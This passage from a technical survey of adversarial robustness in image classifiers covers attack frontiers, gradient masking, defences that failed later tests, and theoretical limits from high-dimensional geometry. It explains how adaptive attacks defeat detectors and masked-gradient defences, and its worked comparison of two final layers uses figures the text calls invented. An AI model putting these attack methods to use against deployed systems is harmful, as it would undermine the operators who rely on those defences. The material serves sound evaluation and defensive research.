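| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

At a radius of 0.5, each attack alone leaves three of the four images correctly classified, for an accuracy of 75%. Using the smaller distance for each image leaves only C and D, so the combined estimate is 50%. Repeating the count at every radius gives the full curve of accuracy against radius.

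Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call the curve from the smallest distances in a pool of attacks the attack frontier. Running every attack in the pool for as long as possible takes too much computation, so they look for a cheaper combination that comes close. They measure cost in queries, where each forward or backward pass through the model counts as one. The method works in three steps:

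1. Run all the attacks on a set of training models and record the distances found after each number of queries.
2. Starting with no attacks, repeatedly add the one, or extend the one, that brings the average curve closest to the frontier per extra query.
3. Stop when the query budget is used up. They saved combinations at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each an extension of the one before.

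The pool contains seven algorithms, including a version of APGD that shrinks its radius after each success and expands it after each failure. Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The table compares the largest combination with AutoAttack on those 13 models.

| | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
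|---|---|---|---|
| Models on which it matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Models on which it did so at the standard radius | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Average robust accuracy at the standard radius, relative to AutoAttack | −0.6 | −1.5 | +0.2 |

Lower accuracy under attack means a stronger attack. The clearest improvement is in L2, where the 4,000-query version already matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at the standard radius. For one ImageNet network, the accuracy estimate fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. In L∞, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the radius most papers report.

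The comparison over the whole curve is less reliable. AutoAttack runs at a single radius, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below those lines, this makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The largest combination also uses more computation than AutoAttack, which needed at most about 7,000 queries per image on the held-out models.

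They also found that a ranking can depend heavily on the radius. When they used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences at ten L2 radii, 17 defences moved by at least five places. Some of this movement may be noise, because at very large radii most accuracies are close to zero and a few images can change the order. But some reversals are substantial. At the standard L2 radius of 0.5, a network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together kept 58.9% accuracy, compared with about 70% for a network trained only against L∞ attacks. At larger radii, the network trained against all three was more robust.

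Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the area under the curve, which avoids choosing a radius. They divide this area by that of an ideal model that matches the pool's best defence for each image. The two networks above then score 60.4% and 59.5%, almost a tie. However, the area includes radii large enough to change what an image shows. The score also doesn't show where on the curve a defence is strong, so the curve itself is more useful when the threat model is known.

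A partial test can be enough to reject a weak defence. If a new defence's measured robustness curve is already below an established defence's after 4,000 queries, more queries cannot raise it. This does not prove that the established defence is better, because its curve is also an upper bound on its robustness.

The attack pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, so it does not reliably test models that mask their gradients. For a distance-based model, the tester should first take the logarithm of the scores and then add a gradient-free attack. Where certificates exist, plotting certified accuracy on the same axes as accuracy under attack shows how much remains uncertain at each radius.

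### A worked comparison of two last layers

Suppose someone claims that a Gaussian layer is more robust than an inner-product layer. The Gaussian layer scores each class by exp(−r²/2), where r is the feature distance from the class's centre, and picks the nearest centre by comparing distances. Both layers use the same frozen extractor from an adversarially trained network and have had the same extra training and tuning. The table gives invented but plausible results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ radius of 8/255.

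| Test | Inner products | Gaussian centres |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| PGD on the original scores | 53.0 | 83.9 |
| Square Attack | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| APGD on scores or log-scores | 50.1 | 51.3 |
| All attacks, image by image | 49.8 | 50.6 |

The Gaussian layer appears to be 31 points better under PGD. But Square Attack lowers its accuracy by 24 points more than PGD does, which is a sign of gradient masking. Nearly all of the gradients are zero, because typical feature distances are around 20. Running APGD on log-scores, which give the same predictions, removes almost all of the advantage.

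The remaining difference is 0.8 points, or eight images. Since both layers were tested on the same images, the tester should count the images on which their results differ. Suppose 40 images withstand the attacks only with the Gaussian layer and 32 only with the inner-product layer. The standard error of the difference is about √(40 + 32), or 8.5 images, so the result is consistent with no difference. More test images would make the estimate of the difference more precise, and refitting both layers with several random seeds would show how much the results vary between runs.

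The tester can also compare the two layers' exact feature-space margins. If those are similar too, there is no reason to expect one layer to be more robust on this extractor. This may not hold when the extractor is trained together with each layer.

### Checklist

Before testing:

- Write down the norm, the radii, the test images, the attacker's knowledge and the treatment of rejections.
- Give both models the same data, training time and number of tuning runs, and match their clean accuracy.
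- Check for gradients that are exactly zero. Replace tiny similarities with log-scores.

During testing:

- Run AutoAttack, and a minimum-norm attack for the curve.
- Run a gradient-free attack from several starting points, and transfer images from at least one other model.
- Build an attack on the actual decision rule, including any rejection step, and repeat it if the model changes.
- Raise the radius until accuracy reaches the level of guessing. If it never does, fix the attack.

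In the report:

- Give clean accuracy, the whole curve for each norm, and the image-by-image result over all attacks.
- State the number of images, the variation between training runs and the computation spent on each attack.
- Publish the model's weights and code so that other people can attack it.

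## Geometric defences that failed and the limits theory sets

Many defences that measure or reshape feature space have failed independent tests. Some detect adversarial images by their features, which tend to be unusual. Others use training losses that push the features of different classes further apart.

### Detectors that measured how typical an input is

Feinman and colleagues (2017) proposed a kernel-density detector, which uses a Gaussian kernel to compare an input's last hidden layer with that of every training image in the predicted class, then adds up the similarities. A low total marks the input as suspicious. Combined with a measure of the network's uncertainty, this score ranked adversarial images as more suspicious than other images 85% to 93% of the time. Carlini and Wagner (2017) then tested this detector and nine others, and defeated all ten with attacks that took the detector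 into account. The earlier attacks were designed only to change the predicted class, not to keep the features typical, so their images tended to have low density. An attacker who knew about the detector could avoid this.

Ma and colleagues (2018) measured local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The local dimension is 2 if doubling the distance quadruples the number of neighbours, and 3 if it multiplies the number by eight. Adversarial images had higher values than ordinary ones, and a detector based on this measure outperformed kernel density against the five attacks tested. *Obfuscated Gradients* later reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5% at an L∞ radius of 0.031. The attack didn't need to target the detector, which missed images that the network misclassified with high confidence. The original tests had used attacks that stopped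 soon after crossing the decision boundary.

Deep k-nearest neighbours, by Papernot and McDaniel (2018), finds the closest training images in every layer and checks how many of them support the predicted class. Early attacks on it were weak because the set of neighbours changes abruptly, leaving no gradient to follow. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) replaced this abrupt change with a smooth approximation, and their attack was much more successful.

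### Losses that pushed classes apart

Mustafa and colleagues (2019) trained networks to pull each image's features towards its class centre and away from the other centres in several layers. They reported 32.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks of about 8/255. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0.3%.

Pang and colleagues (2020) fixed the class centres, which they called Max-Mahalanobis centres, as far apart as possible, then trained the network to bring features close to the right one. Tramèr and colleagues found that the usual cross-entropy attack was poorly suited to this layer. With a loss based on the distances, they brought the accuracy of the ordinarily trained version close to zero. A version with adversarial training did better, but AutoAttack still lowered its accuracy from a reported 55.0% to 43.5%, about the same as the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' network, which has an ordinary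 last layer. There is therefore little sign that the centres added anything to adversarial training.

### Why separated features are not enough

A network can separate its clean features perfectly and still be vulnerable to small perturbations. Suppose the input is a single number x, and the extractor computes tanh(1000x), which is close to −1 for negative x and +1 for positive x. If the two classes lie at x = −1 and x = 1, their features are −1 and +1, and the input-space margin is 1. If the classes lie at x = −0.01 and x = 0.01, their features are still −1 and +1 to eight decimal places, but the margin is only 0.01, so the margin cannot be determined from the clean features.

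Separation losses and feature-space detectors do not limit how far an input change can move the features. A separation loss increases the margin m in the robustness bound m/L, but it does not constrain the Lipschitz constant L, which may grow just as fast. A detector's threshold is also a distance in feature space, so it has the same weakness.

The extractor in the example is also nearly flat at x = 0.01, where its slope is about 0.000008, although the feature changes sign only 0.01 away. Training that packs features tightly around their centres can flatten the function in this way at the training images, and a standard attack then fails because the gradient is tiny, even though the boundary is close. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes how much of the data lies within a given radius of the boundary from whether a particular attack can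 reach the boundary. On this account, gradient masking changes only the second.

Recent cases follow the same pattern. One defence combined predictions from a network's intermediate layers at several noisy image resolutions. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* lowered the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 4%. In 2026, Yadav and colleagues found severe masking in their own random-feature version of the Laplacian kernel. The evidence for gains from Wang's 2026 distance layer comes from Wang's own tests.

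Some geometric methods have held up, and all of them change the feature extractor or how it is trained. Certificates for Lipschitz networks and L∞-distance networks cover every attack within the certified radius, provided the code is correct. MeanSparse leads the RobustBench tables, but it was applied to networks that had already been adversarially trained.

### Errors close to almost every point

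These repeated failures raise the question of whether any classifier could do better. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the artificial problem of distinguishing points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 from points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A classifier can label every point correctly just by measuring its distance from the centre.

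Suppose a classifier is not quite perfect and gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, in 500 dimensions. Wherever those errors are, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest one is at most about

Φ⁻¹(0.99) / √500 = 2.33 / 22.4 = 0.104

where Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile. That is a tenth of the sphere's radius. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 apart, and the other class is 0.3 away.

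Even a classifier that rarely errs on a high-dimensional sphere can leave most points close to an error, because of concentration of measure, the tendency of points in many dimensions to crowd together along any given direction. On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045. Whichever direction is called "up", nearly all of the sphere's points lie within 0.13 of the equator. A classifier keeps its errors as far as possible from the other points, on average, by gathering them in a cap around one pole. But a cap that holds 1% of the points must reach down to a height of 0.104, and most points are near the equator, just below the cap's edge.

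Improving accuracy increases the average distance to the nearest error very slowly. The error rate has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000 to double that distance to 0.21. More dimensions make the problem worse. With 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the average distance is at most 0.042 at an error rate of 1 in 100.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from the 500-dimensional spheres. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points. They then ran PGD from points on the inner sphere, moving the result back to the sphere after every step, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18. The upper bound on this average distance for an error rate of one in ten million is 0.23, so the network's errors were not much closer than the geometry requires.

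A simpler network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, one per axis, and the network makes no errors if they all lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside this range, but Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate far below one in a billion. A random point has a small component along every axis, so the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can prevent this by moving the point towards a single axis whose coefficient is out of range. With unlimited training data, the same network learned 500 correct coefficients and had no adversarial examples.

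The spheres results are also evidence against two kinds of defence. Moving an input back towards the surface where real data lie should not fix these errors, because they are already on that surface. Detecting signs of tampering should not work either. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples in this problem have no distinguishing mark, since most misclassified points on the sphere lie close to correctly classified ones, whether or not an attacker produced them.

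### Why images may escape the bound

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. Zhao treats the result as a warning about geometry and doubts that it alone explains adversarial examples in practice, since real images may lie near a structured surface with far fewer dimensions.

A sphere varies equally in all directions, while handwritten digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most. Gilmer and colleagues measured the effect of this difference on MNIST. They took the direction of greatest variation and marked the 1% of images furthest along it as errors. The average L2 distance to this invented error region was 6.59. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the shape of the data allows errors to be about five times as far away. Placing the error region along a direction of low variation instead reduced the average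 distance to 0.084, although the region held only 0.01% of the data. The average distance can therefore depend much more on where the errors lie than on how many there are.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell explain adversarial examples by the number of directions that lead away from the data. If the images of a dataset formed a 30-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space, a step in any of the other 3,042 directions would leave the surface. Training images constrain the classifier on the surface but do little to constrain it just beside the surface. On this account, a classifier can have perfect accuracy even when its decision boundary runs very close to the data. Adversarial training adds perturbed images to fill the gap, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that this uses samples inefficiently.

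### How far apart image classes are

If images of different classes were nearly identical, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. To see whether they are, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found the closest pair of images with different labels in each of four datasets. All distances in the table are L∞, and the last column gives the training distance divided by twice the attack radius. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

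| Dataset | Radius | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Training distance ÷ 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The figures exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. On MNIST, the more common radius of 0.3 would reduce the ratio to 1.2, which is still above 1.

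Yang and colleagues proved that such separation guarantees that a perfect robust classifier exists. Suppose every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of another. The classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. For an unaltered image, the hit distance is 0 and the miss distance is at least 2r, so the hit-and-miss certificate covers every change smaller than r.

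The measurements support this conclusion less firmly than they seem to. An L∞ distance depends only on the value that differs most, so two CIFAR-10 images can be 0.21 apart even if only one of their 3,072 values differs by that much. A larger sample could also contain a closer pair. The table also covers only images in the datasets. Tramèr and colleagues altered some MNIST digits by 0.3 so that people judged them to be different digits, although every digit in the dataset is more than 0.6 from any digit of another class. A classifier that was perfect by Yang and colleagues' definition would misclassify those altered digits.

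The proof also assumes that the classifier has access to every possible image of each class. A nearest-neighbour rule has only the training images, and a new photograph of a cat may be no closer to the training images of cats than to those of dogs.

### Robust classifiers that exist but are hard to learn

Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks much better on training images than on test images. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, one such network's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was about 93% on training images but 43.5% on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap. With TRADES, it raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%. It did not help ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack was 43.1% with dropout and 43.5% without it.

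Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed data for which this gap is almost unavoidable. Each input has d features. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last feature is a tiny number δ with the same sign as the label. A linear classifier that reads only the last feature is always right, but an attacker can set that feature to zero. A robust classifier has to learn the rule, which is a list of 2^(d−1) labels.

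With 23 features, the first 22 can take 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, a learner without the last feature can only guess. Its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible secret rules, is therefore at most 50.6%, although a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists. Schmidt and colleagues earlier described data on which robustness needs about √d times as many examples. Here the number of examples needed grows as 2^d.

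Prach and Lampert also prove that if some classifier for d-dimensional inputs is robust to L∞ changes of size δ, a nearest-neighbour rule with 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples reaches 99% robust accuracy at half that radius. If CIFAR-10's true classes were as far apart as its training images, δ would be about 0.106, and the formula would call for 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images. This number is sufficient but not shown to be necessary, and a learner might need fewer images by exploiting their structure. But the theorem does not guarantee that a practical amount of data is enough to learn a robust classifier, even when one exists.

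Real data partly resemble the construction. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them:

| Components kept | Share of variance | Test accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

So faint patterns are very useful to an ordinary network, while the strongest patterns generalise poorly. When Prach and Lampert kept only the first 16 components and those after the 512th, an ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy and a robust one reached 35% certified accuracy.

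The size of a pattern does not determine whether a robust classifier can use it, though. CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the part of an image in the 2% subspace typically has an L2 length of about 2, well above the attack radius of 0.14 in these experiments. The part in the last 1,024 components has a length of about 0.2, so an attacker can erase most of it.

The poor robust accuracy probably comes from a shortage of data rather than limited capacity. A Lipschitz network learned the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, with certificates at an L2 radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert also built one architecture that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the training loss. The large gains from generated images in adversarial training fit this explanation.

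### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved that for one kind of data, high accuracy rules out high robust accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem on conflicting norms reuses this kind of data, with many weak features and one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time.

After an L∞ attack on its weak features, a class +1 input resembles a clean class −1 input, except that the strong feature is +1 in 95% of cases instead of 5%. Any input is therefore at most 19 times as common among attacked +1 inputs as among clean −1 inputs. If a classifier labels 1% of clean −1 inputs as +1, it can correctly label at most 19% of attacked +1 inputs. The same holds with the classes swapped, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 95%.

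Yang and colleagues point out that the theorem requires an attack radius at least twice the average of the weak features, and classes that overlap. The classes overlap here because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the normally distributed weak features can take any value. If classes are more than twice the radius apart, the theorem does not apply. They conclude that robust image classifiers lose clean accuracy because of current training methods. Their measurements make this plausible for the standard datasets, whose makers chose clear pictures. It is less plausible for tasks such as medical diagnosis, where two patients with the same measurements can have different conditions.

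### The cost of a boundary in noisy data

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, analyse overlapping classes more generally. They compare a classifier's error with the Bayes-optimal classifier's error on clean inputs. The ordinary excess is the classifier's error on clean inputs minus this benchmark, and the adversarial excess is its error under attack minus the same benchmark. They also define boundary susceptibility as the share of inputs that have a point with a different predicted class within the attack radius.

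For every two-class classifier and every data distribution, the adversarial excess is provably at most the sum of the ordinary excess and the boundary susceptibility, and at least half that sum. The proof has two cases for each input. If the classifier gives the same answer throughout the ball around the input, an attack changes nothing. If it gives both answers, the attacker can always cause an error, which adds between 0.5 and 1 to the error at that point. For example, a classifier with an ordinary excess of 2% and a susceptibility of 6% has an adversarial excess between 4% and 8%.

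It also explains when a classifier should ignore detail. Suppose the more likely label alternates between narrow stripes of width h, and the label probabilities change gradually across them. Ignoring a stripe lowers clean accuracy by an amount proportional to h². Following it creates a boundary and makes all inputs within r of that boundary vulnerable, a loss proportional to r. Constants aside, the two losses are equal when h is about √r, so with a radius of 0.01 it is better to smooth over stripes narrower than about 0.1, ten times the radius.

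Zhang and colleagues use this to find the best rate at which any learning method can improve. Let n be the number of training points and d the number of inputs. The exponent β describes how smoothly the label probability varies, and α describes how rare inputs with a probability near one half are. If αβ is below 1 and the data are equally smooth in every direction, the smallest adversarial excess that a method can guarantee is proportional to

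n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

With d = 1, β = 1 and α = ½, this is n^(−1/2) + r^(3/4). For 10,000 training points and a radius of 0.01, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.032. Four times as much data would halve the first term but leave the second unchanged. In the worst case, even knowing the exact distribution would not remove the second term. If smoothness differs between directions, the first term depends on an average of the smoothness across directions, while the second depends only on the least smooth direction.

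There is also a proven trade-off between performance on clean data and robustness. When r is n^(−1/2) in this example, a method with the best possible rate on clean data has an adversarial excess that is larger than necessary by a factor proportional to n^(1/24). With a million training points, n^(1/24) is about 1.8, so the trade-off is mild.

This theory does not contradict Yang and colleagues' result for separated classes. Zhang and colleagues assume that data occur everywhere in the input space, including right next to the boundary on both sides, so there is no empty gap in which to place the boundary. That assumption suits a table with a few noisy measurements much better than photographs. Even if it held for images, the rates would be of little use, because with 3,072 inputs and the same α and β, ten times as much data would reduce the first term by only 0.1%.

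Zhang and colleagues compared a method based on their theory with four others on a breast cancer dataset with three measurements per case. Their method's average error over 17 attack radii was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for adversarial training of a neural network and 8.9% for nearest neighbours with adversarial pruning. The lead over adversarial training is small, and the dataset has only 569 cases.

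### How vulnerability grows with the radius

Huang studies what happens when the attack radius increases slightly. If the radius goes up by t, the share of inputs that become newly vulnerable grows as t^γ, where

γ = (m − k) / b

Here m is the dimension of the surface the data lie on, and k is the dimension of the set of inputs that are only just vulnerable at the old radius. The value b describes how the distance to the boundary increases away from that set (1 for a steady increase, 2 for one that starts out flat).

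In the regular case, k is m − 1 and b is 1, so γ is 1 and doubling t doubles the number of newly vulnerable inputs. If vulnerability spreads from a single point on a three-dimensional surface, γ is 3 and doubling t multiplies the number by eight. If the distance to the boundary starts out flat, with k = m − 1 and b = 2, γ is ½. Many inputs then become vulnerable almost at once, and doubling t increases the number by only 41%.

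Two classifiers with the same robust accuracy at one radius can therefore differ sharply at a slightly larger one. The law requires the distance to the boundary to vary regularly near the inputs in question. Huang presents no experiments, so the values of γ for real networks are unknown. Measuring accuracy at closely spaced radii would give a rough estimate of γ, as long as the attacks are strong enough to find most of the vulnerable inputs.
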